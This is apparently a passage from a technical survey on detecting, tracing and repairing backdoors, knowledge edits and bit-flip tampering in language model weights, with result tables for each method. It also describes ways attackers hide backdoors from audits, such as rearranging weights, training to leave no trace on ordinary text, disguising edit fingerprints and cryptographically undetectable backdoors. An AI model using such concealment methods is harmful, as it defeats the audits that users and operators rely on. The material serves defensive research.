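Whether a change is benign depends on what the customer asked for. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a short brief stating what the update was supposed to do, along with a one-page summary of the weight difference. A script produced the summary, which listed the tokens that the update affected most and how many clean updates showed the same effect. Neither the script nor GPT-6 Astra ran any text through the updated model.

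The main backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host when a trigger phrase appeared. One page showed that the update had raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which ended every host name in the sample tasks. None of 22 clean updates had done this.

| Evidence | Reader | Backdoored updates flagged | Clean updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
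| Weight summary | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Weight summary | Simple script | 40 of 47 | 26 of 320 |
| Comparison of outputs | GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Comparison of outputs | One-line script | 39 of 47 | 10 of 320 |

The language model described the change correctly in all 40 cases. It flagged only one of the 47 when the brief said the customer wanted this redirect. It also raised fewer false alarms than the simple script, but across all groups of updates in the main comparison, its accuracy was 92.8% and the script's was 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another script caught 40 of the 47 with no more false alarms than the language model, but only after Bulut had adjusted its threshold on the test data.

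The last two rows of the table come from running the old and new versions of the model on six ordinary tasks and listing the tokens that had become more likely. This took twelve runs. It didn't require knowing the trigger, because the backdoor also slightly affected ordinary answers. Reading the weights therefore had no demonstrated advantage over running the model.

Bulut's reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored low-rank (LoRA) adapters from the weight summary, but flagged 41 of them from the outputs. The adapters changed only attention matrices, and half of the summary described the last feed-forward block, which was unchanged. The result shows a gap in this summary and doesn't mean that adapter weights can't be used to detect a backdoor. An adapter file contains only the change to the weights, so an auditor doesn't need to subtract the original weights to find it. Bulut describes other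 tools made for adapters, including PEFTGuard (a classifier trained on labelled examples) and a scanner that the security company CrowdStrike published in November 2026.

The method also did poorly on changes it wasn't designed for. It caught 14 of 16 redirects to a different destination, but only 6 of 15 updates that added an extra request and none of 12 that altered one character of the host name. It caught two of 16 harmful updates based on ideas generated by another language model. The main tests used a model with 270 million weights. In a smaller trial on a model with a billion weights, the reviewer flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of 27 clean ones. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

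A false-positive rate of 2.2% is low for a single review but high for routine screening. If one update in a thousand had this backdoor, only about one alarm in 27 would be genuine. But each alarm comes with a specific claim, such as that a host name was changed, which a person can check in minutes.

### Attackers who expect a comparison

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested attackers who adapt. They planted five backdoors in a model with four billion weights and compared each altered model with the original by its weights, its activations on ordinary text and its output probabilities on such text. Each comparison produced a ranked list of words. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, the table shows how high the first whale-related word ranked among 72,558 words.

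| Version of the backdoored model | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Rewritten in an equivalent form | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Changed only in certain matrices | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single comparison worked against every version, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using more than one kind. The attacker in the second row had an unrealistic advantage, because the training suppressed exactly the words the researchers later looked for. Other traces of the behaviour might have remained.

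The rewritten model computes exactly the same outputs as the ordinary backdoored one, but its weights are arranged differently. An auditor comparing the weights with the old ones should notice this, because fine-tuning usually moves each weight slightly, whereas a rearranged matrix differs from the old one about as much as an unrelated matrix would. The auditor could then reject the update, or try to match the neurons up again before repeating the comparison.

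These rankings are also hard to interpret without knowing what to look for. The researchers knew they were looking for whales, but an auditor would have to notice that "whale" is suspicious in a list that also contains "the" and "for". For each backdoor, the researchers therefore trained a harmless control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In most cases, the telltale words ranked high only for the backdoored model. The exception was an adapter that switched off refusals, where words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked just as high for the control. An auditor could infer from these words that the training had involved refusals, but so do many legitimate updates.

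An earlier version can also help find the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens that the changed matrices responded to more strongly than before, and a trigger word ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. But it ranked just as high for the controls, which had been trained on the same words. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses a similar signal and, according to Bulut, compares each token with clean fine-tunes to find part of the trigger phrase. With either method, someone still has to test the candidate in a prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

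### Re-running training steps

A customer with access to the developer's training records can check how the new version came about. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a protocol called proof of training steps, or PoTS. The developer hands over the weights before and after one training step, along with the data batch d and the settings. In its simplest form, the step is

W_after = W_before − η × ∇L(W_before; d)

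where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η sets the size of the step. The auditor repeats this calculation for the last layers only and measures the distance between the two results. Leaving the earlier layers frozen doesn't affect a single step, because the gradient depends only on the weights before it. If the developer was honest, the results should match apart from rounding.

The check took as little as a third as long as the original step. In three of the four small models tested, the distance rose clearly when undeclared backdoor examples made up a tenth of the batch. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, a check of the final layer alone detected the poisoning only when it affected about half the batch, though including a few more layers helped. Three hidden training steps made the distance more than three times as large as a single poisoned step did. Seddik and colleagues report these distances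 without a false-positive rate, so it isn't clear how often an honest developer would fail the check.

Auditors can check a random sample of training steps instead of every one. If they check 5% of the steps and the backdoor takes 60 poisoned steps, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one of those 60. A change confined to one step would usually go undetected. The comparison also covers only the last layers, so it doesn't cover edits to other layers or edits made after training ends. A signature on the finished model can rule out later changes.

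PoTS shows that the developer followed the declared recipe, so if the declared data contains the poisoned examples, the auditor will reproduce the backdoor and approve it. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the developer. PoTS is of limited use for LoRA, which leaves the final layer unchanged. Seddik and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

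### Finding a planted fact without an earlier version

With only the suspect file, an auditor can't calculate ΔW, but a rank-one knowledge edit may still be strong enough to stand out in the edited matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) decomposed such matrices and compared the strongest component with the edit. In GPT2-XL the two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama-3-8B the similarity was only 0.20, because the edit was spread over several of the strongest components.

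They then deleted the strongest parts and asked the edited question again. The table gives the best setting for each model. The last two columns show how often the model's next token matched its answer from before the edit and how often it still matched the planted answer.

| Model | Parts deleted | Original answer | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
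| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Repairing an edited model by deleting parts of it requires no knowledge of the planted fact, and on six general tests the repaired Llama model did about as well as the edited one. Deleting parts can also help to detect an edit. As Youssef and colleagues deleted more parts, an edited GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations of an unrelated text, compared with 1.37 for an unedited one. For Llama, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. The difference is real, but we can't tell from these averages how many unedited models a threshold between them would flag.

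Youssef and colleagues also trained part of the model to identify the planted answer from an edited matrix. It was right in 89% to 99.7% of cases for the usual kinds of fact. However, they trained it on 600 known edits of the same model, so someone with no clean copy would have to make those practice edits on a matrix that may already contain the attacker's edit.

Other methods rely on the model's behaviour. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses classifiers that examine a model's internal states and output probabilities, but the tester has to supply the fact to check. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) learned a reusable addition to the prompt that restored the original answer for 80% of previously unseen edits. Such methods can work because an edit often suppresses a fact without erasing it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) concluded the same in *One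 Mask to Rule Them All*, after finding that switching off one fixed set of weights undid over 70% of new edits.

A publisher may have used the same tools as an attacker to make legitimate corrections, so signs of editing don't prove an attack, and undoing every edit could restore old mistakes. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove chosen edits while keeping others, which works if there aren't too many.

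These results mostly concern edits that nobody tried to hide. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to disguise the fingerprint that an edit's subject leaves in the weight change. The disguise is meant to protect private data, but an attacker could presumably use it too, at least against investigators who rely on that fingerprint.

### Neurons that look out of place

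A backdoor built from a few rewritten neurons leaves a different trace. To produce a particular token when the trigger appears, such a neuron needs an output vector d that points towards that token and is large enough to outweigh everything else. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five statistics of a neuron's weights, including the lengths of g, u and d and how closely g and u align. They also gave whole models to two AI agents, which could inspect the weights and run each model for up to two hours.

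| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five-statistic detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |

Astra gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, so its single false alarm is not strong evidence of accuracy. Opus 5.5 did give verdicts, but it wrongly classified 47 of the edited models as clean.

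The detector's false-positive rate of 9.7% was measured on only 31 clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. At 9.7%, a hub with 1.92 million models would get about 186,000 false alarms. A hub could use the detector to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to block uploads.

The edited models were all variants of three originals and were all made with the same method of attack. Three of the five statistics follow directly from how that method works. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the statistics would detect other kinds of edit, or edits by an attacker who shapes the neurons to look ordinary. More general statistics have been less reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their monitor to the weights themselves instead of the weight difference, it worked perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others.

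### Recovering a hidden trigger

An auditor who recovered the trigger could confirm the backdoor with a single prompt, but searching for triggers directly has worked poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that gradient-based searches for triggers in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as picking sentences at random.

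Newer scanners look for signs of a backdoor that are easier to find. BAIT, published in 2025, queries the model to search for the attacker's intended output, and doesn't need the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that Microsoft released in 2026, relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It lets the model write freely, collects strings that keep recurring, and tests whether any of them affects the model's attention and output as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, but it is aimed mainly at fixed strings and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

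Two later studies tried the scanner's first step on their own backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) collected 512 freely generated texts from a model whose backdoor concerned Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. Petrowitsch and colleagues collected 2,000 texts from each of their models, and no trigger word ranked higher than 2,950th among the words that had become more common. Neither study ran the complete scanner, but both suggest that memorised triggers don't always appear in a model's output.

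An attacker who calculates new weights directly uses no poisoned training examples, so the model has none to memorise. A scanner that depends on the model leaking such examples is therefore unlikely to find the backdoor.

Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier applied to a model's activations predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether the model was about to misbehave. The researchers had trained those models to misbehave on cue, and the signal may be weaker in a different model or when an attacker expects the classifier.

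### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

Their first proof concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. The attacker adds to a classifier a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Anyone who found a triggering input without the attacker's private key would have forged a signature, so finding the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. This works for any classifier, so the argument extends to language models, because choosing the next token is a form of classification. It doesn't protect the attacker from someone who inspects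 the weights, because the signature checker is visible there as an extra component.

A second set of proofs covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. In these proofs, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from and otherwise trains honestly. The proofs apply to two simple kinds of network, neither of which is a trained transformer. One learns from a fixed set of random features, and its proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a lattice problem, is hard. The other is a random network with one hidden layer, and its proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

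Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to larger networks and language models in 2024. Their proof assumes that honest developers also pass their models through a form of cryptographic obfuscation, which hides how a program works. Developers don't release models in that form.

The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee based on prompts alone for language models as they are published today. They don't show that the weights of an edited model must look normal, and most of the edits described above didn't use cryptography to hide the change. The theorems also don't affect a comparison with a trusted copy.

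The main reply to these theorems is that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) how this can work when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer f is a linear function, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. To get the answer for x, the user picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts. In arithmetic where numbers wrap around, both questions are completely random when considered separately, so a trigger hidden in x has no special effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of all inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the process with three values of r and taking the majority lowers that to about 0.1%.

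With this method, the user never learns whether the model had a backdoor. The method depends on knowing how the correct answers to different questions are related, and nobody knows such a rule for language in general. For example, the answer to a medical question can't be calculated from the answer to the same question with random text added. The proofs therefore don't cover language models, and attempts to remove backdoors from these models have to rely on experiments.

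## Limiting the damage and repairing a tampered model

An operator can reduce the harm from an undetected edit. SafeNeuron does this during training by spreading refusal over more neurons. Other methods change how a trained model stores its weights, and most defend against bit flips.

### Spreading out the large values

A changed weight does the most damage when it multiplies one of a model's few unusually large activations. Liu and Chen's method, Rotated Robustness, mixes each of these activations with many smaller ones, without retraining the model.

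The basic step replaces two numbers, a and b, with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Suppose a layer's inputs are 6 and 0.2 and the weights that multiply them are 0.03 and 0.5. The output is 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28. After mixing, the inputs are about 4.38 and 4.10, and the weights are about 0.375 and −0.332. The output is still 0.28, because mixing the inputs and the weights in the same way leaves the sum of their products unchanged. For a whole layer, with the inputs written as a row x,

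xW = (xQ)(QᵀW)

where Q is the complete mixing matrix, for which QQᵀ is the identity. The operator calculates QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. The running model has to calculate xQ for each token, which takes extra time.

Each further round of mixing doubles the number of coordinates that share a large value and divides its size in each by √2. After 12 rounds, the 6 is spread over 4,096 coordinates and adds 6/64, or about 0.09, to each. If the other inputs were all about 0.2, a typical coordinate is now about 0.22. A flip that changes a weight by 1.28 now shifts the output by about 0.3 whichever weight it hits, whereas before mixing it shifted the output by 7.7 if it hit the weight for the large input.

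To save time, the method measures the inputs on sample text and gives only the largest ones the full number of rounds. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 when the inputs were ranked by measurement and 181,000 when they were ranked at random, with the same amount of mixing in both cases.

Liu and Chen tested eight models with 8-bit weights. They repeated the search for harmful bits on each defended version and counted the flips needed to push perplexity above 100, stopping at 100 flips. They measured the added time on four of the models. FaR is an earlier defence that shares the work of important connections with unimportant ones, and QuaRot is a general rotation method designed to improve quantization.

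| Defence | Flips before collapse | Added time to read a prompt | Added time per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | none | none |
| FaR | at most 46 | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% |
| RADAR | at most 100 | 2% to 5% | −1% to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40 to over 100 | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 to over 100 | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% |

Rotated Robustness also increased the model's storage by 0.1% to 0.6%. It outperformed QuaRot only on the three smallest models, all with half a billion weights or fewer. On the five larger ones, neither rotated version collapsed within 100 flips. An operator who already rotates a model to quantize it may therefore have most of this protection.

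Mixing changes the outputs because the operator has to quantize the mixed weights again, but the effect seems to be tiny. The defended Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.20 even after 30 chosen flips, compared with 5.18 for the undamaged original. Qwen2.5-7B kept roughly its normal accuracy on three tests after 100 flips, though each test had only 100 to 400 questions, too few to reveal a drop of a point or two.

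Random bit flips test reliability rather than security. At a rate of three flips per ten thousand bits, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity exceeded 100 in 3.4% of 1,000 trials and reached 32,500 in the worst trial. The rotated version's perplexity never rose above 8.43.

These results cover only the 8-bit weights of the model's large matrices. The method leaves the embeddings, normalization settings and quantization scales unprotected. It would also do little for bfloat16 weights, where one flip can produce a weight of 5 × 10^36, because the product is still enormous after the input is shrunk 64 times. Mixing doesn't change what the weights compute, so any backdoor already in the model remains.

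### Clipping and light fine-tuning

Clipping is much simpler. The operator records the smallest and largest weight in each layer, and the server resets any weight outside that range to the nearest limit. In bfloat16, this would reduce 5 × 10^36 to the largest weight recorded for its layer. Clipping barely helps an 8-bit model, because the format already limits how far a flip can move a weight. In the earlier example with a scale of 0.005, the only out-of-range value a flip could produce was −0.64, which clipping would change to −0.635.

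Yan and colleagues tested clipping as a defence against the bit flips that make replies run to the length limit. They also tried light fine-tuning, three passes of LoRA training on ordinary instructions and answers, in case that moved the critical bits. The table shows the share of replies that still reached 2,048 tokens.

| Model | No defence | Clipping | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 100% | 98% | 94% |
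| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 99% | 79% | 94% |

Both defences largely failed. Even in the best result, the model's replies averaged 1,775 tokens, compared with its normal 260. The paper's main results give 98% for the undefended Qwen model, so clipping may have had no effect on it. Fine-tuning had an unusual advantage in this test because the training set appears to have included the 100 test prompts with answers of normal length.

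### Coarser number formats

Storing weights in fewer bits limits the damage from random bit flips. *From Arithmetic to Logic*, a 2026 study of neural networks in general, found that 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point models fell to chance accuracy when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about one wrong bit in 1,000. However, such low precision can reduce a model's accuracy even when no bits are wrong.

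Coarser formats give much less protection against chosen flips, as the single flips in *SBFA* and *Invisible Hands* showed.

### Extra protection for the most sensitive bits

Memory has room for only a few check bits, so several designs use them to protect the bits where errors matter most. *UniCASE* (2026) has five check bits for each 16-bit weight, which can distinguish 32 cases. Correcting every single error and every run of two or three adjacent errors would require 46 cases: 16 single errors, 15 pairs, 14 triples and one for no error. *UniCASE* therefore leaves the least important bits unprotected. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) found that damage rises abruptly above a certain bit position, which is bit 4 for bfloat16 (counting the lowest bit as 0).

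*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) protects the approximate size of a number instead of its bits. The memory hardware assigns each number to one of a few ranges and stores check bits for the range labels. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the labels. If a label is wrong, the hardware replaces the number with a typical value from the correct range. With the same number of check bits as current GPU memory, the design can handle two completely corrupted 32-bit values in a 32-byte block.

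Random errors at a rate of one bit in a billion usually reduced an unprotected Llama-3.2-1B to guessing. With RangeGuard, the model kept working at a rate of one in a million. But RangeGuard ignores any change that keeps a number within the same range, and one example in the paper puts every number with a magnitude below 2 into a single range. Nearly all weights fall in that range, so an attacker could change one drastically without triggering a repair. The evaluation covers random faults and common hardware failures, but not bit flips chosen by an attacker.

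In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) store the check bits in the model itself. They find the most sensitive layers and protect the top four bits of each weight there. The check bits replace the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no more memory. In the version for language models, each group of 12 weights has 48 protected bits and 88 check bits, and the code can correct up to 12 errors. An attack that flips only sign bits can cause at most 12 errors per group, so the code can always undo it.

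A secret key determines which weights belong to each group, which stops an attacker from concentrating flips in one group. After Xu and colleagues' attack cut the exam accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70% to 37%, the code restored it to 70%. However, the design assumes that errors hit only the protected layers, not the layers that hold the check bits. It also excludes the embedding and output matrices.

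The weights that selective protection should cover depend on the kind of fault, so a defence designed for one kind may miss weights that matter for another. Yu and colleagues found super weights mostly in early layers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), errors in a model's calculations did the most harm in the last three or four layers. Rahaman and colleagues used one ranking for random errors and another for attacks, because the first overlooked small attention matrices that attackers target.

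### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can plan around it, so testing a defence against such an attacker is more informative than testing it against published attacks. Liu and Chen calculated how many bits an attacker with full knowledge of each defence would have to change to reproduce known one-bit failures from three undefended models.

| Defence | What the attacker knew | Result |
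|---|---|---|
| FaR | everything | 1 to 6 bit changes instead of 1 |
| RADAR | everything | 2 bit changes instead of 1 |
| QuaRot | everything | 2,714 to 12,341 bit changes instead of 1 |
| Rotated Robustness | everything | 1,906 to 12,197 bit changes instead of 1 |
| SANAI | the code but not the key | 23 times as many errors for the same damage |

No published Rowhammer attack comes close to making thousands of precise changes, but someone who can write directly to memory could make them. The figures for rotation also cover only the flips needed to recreate particular failures. A different, smaller set of flips might ruin the rotated model, and Liu and Chen say that their results set no lower limit on the number an attack needs.

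*ObfusBFA* (2025) inserts do-nothing instructions at random places in the program that runs a network, so that a planned bit flip hits the wrong bit. An attacker who knew the method but not the random layout had to flip whole ranges of bits and still could not defeat the protection. The experiments used general neural networks. *BARE-AI* (2026), a system that monitors a network's activations, also reports that its warning signals still work under adaptive attacks.

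Yan and colleagues tested clipping and fine-tuning against an attack that wasn't designed to withstand either, so their results may overstate how well both defences work. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* reports that, as of March 2026, no defence was designed for attacks that steer an agent towards a chosen action. Most of the tests above measure whether a model collapses rather than whether an attacker can steer it.

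### Finding the damaged part

Once an operator knows that a model is behaving badly, BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, can help find the cause. If a clean copy is available, the program runs the same text through both models and compares the vectors after each layer. The vectors usually match closely until the damaged layer, where they suddenly diverge. The same comparison inside that layer shows whether the attention block or the feed-forward block is at fault. The program then hashes the few matrices in that block and, where the hashes don't match, compares the matrices entry by entry to find the exact bit that changed.

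For a model with 1.88 billion weights, this leaves about 17 million to compare. Stored hashes of the model's pieces can narrow the search just as well. They are more reliable for a backdoor, because a neuron that stays inactive on the test text may leave no visible difference between the two models.

Without a clean copy, BitFlipScope varies how much each layer adds to the residual stream:

r_after = r_before + α × F(r_before)

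Here F is everything the layer computes, and α is normally 1. The program tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 for each layer and measures the loss on 256 exam questions. Changing α has little effect on the loss in a healthy layer, but in a damaged one a larger α raises the loss a lot and a smaller α lowers it. The program adds up the sizes of these changes and flags any layer whose total is far from the median.

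This method can identify a layer but not an individual weight, and a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has more than 200 million weights. The repair is therefore crude. The operator sets α to zero, which removes the layer's entire contribution.

| Model | Exam accuracy before the flip | After the flip | After removing the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% |

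Removing the layer regained about 80% of the lost accuracy, which could keep a device usable until someone can replace the model. The repaired models still scored 10 and 13 percentage points below the originals. Restoring the damaged matrix from a clean copy fully recovered accuracy in every case.

Karamat and colleagues flagged the right layer without a clean copy in all eight single-flip tests, four on each model, and in two tests with a pair of damaged layers. But they had chosen flips that caused severe damage. A planted fact would hardly change the loss on unrelated exam questions, so there is no reason to expect this version of the method to find one. They also didn't test an attacker who was trying to avoid detection.

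### Repairing weights or reloading them

LM-Fix can repair individual weights without a full copy of the model. Tahmasivand and colleagues multiply each intact weight matrix by a set of test vectors and store the results, treating the weights' bits as whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. Suppose three weights, read this way, are 3, 5 and 2, and the operator has saved their sum, 10. If the 5 changes to 69, the sum becomes 74. Once the program has located the wrong weight, it can subtract the extra 64 to recover the 5. Repairing several wrong weights requires several different sums.

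The stored results take up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model and can restore up to 50 weights per layer. Restoring them this way was more than 100 times faster than reloading the model, but the limit of 50 is too low to repair most deliberate edits, since rewriting even one neuron can change thousands of weights.

Reloading verified weights is slower but replaces every altered weight, including any that the operator hasn't found. Karamat and colleagues object that moving a large model can take a long time and that the saved copy may itself be damaged. The delay is a serious problem on a phone with a poor connection, but in a data centre, a disk that reads 5 gigabytes per second can read a 140-gigabyte model in 28 seconds, and other servers can answer requests in the meantime.

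Reloading the weights is enough to repair the model if the saved copy is genuine, the change affected only the copy in memory, and whatever caused it has stopped. The operator should clear the operating system's file cache before reloading so that the server doesn't load the altered copy again. Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU confirms that the reload worked.

If the same bit changes again, the card probably has a weak memory cell or an attacker is still active, and the operator should take the card out of use. Tahmasivand and colleagues' system alerts staff when faults recur. If an intruder controls the server or its firmware, the operator has to rebuild the machine before trusting any model on it. If the tampering happened before the developer signed the file, reloading it brings the tampering back, so the operator has to return to an earlier trusted version and redo any later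 fine-tuning.

### What to keep for an investigation

Reloading the model destroys the best evidence, so the operator should first stop sending requests to the affected server and copy the weights from its GPU memory. The copy should include the quantization scales, adapters, system prompt and chat template, along with a hash and the time. LM-Fix starts its repair by clearing the cache, which restores service quickly but could erase the only trace of a fault in the cache.

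Comparing the altered copy with a trusted one can suggest how the change happened. A few scattered weights that each differ by one bit point to a memory fault or a Rowhammer attack. Thousands of changes confined to one neuron, or a rank-one pattern across a matrix, point to someone with write access and an editing tool. The comparison can't distinguish an accidental bit flip from a deliberate one, so investigators also need the memory-error logs and records of when the GPU was reset and who was using it.

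The operator should also keep the prompts and replies since the last successful check, with the server and random seed for each. At ten requests per second, a server checked every minute leaves up to 600 suspect replies to review, while one checked weekly leaves up to about six million. Rerunning the prompts on a clean copy of the model can show which replies the edit changed and which customers to warn. If the model was working as an agent, someone also has to review the code it wrote, the packages it installed and the messages it sent, because repairing the weights doesn't undo those actions.
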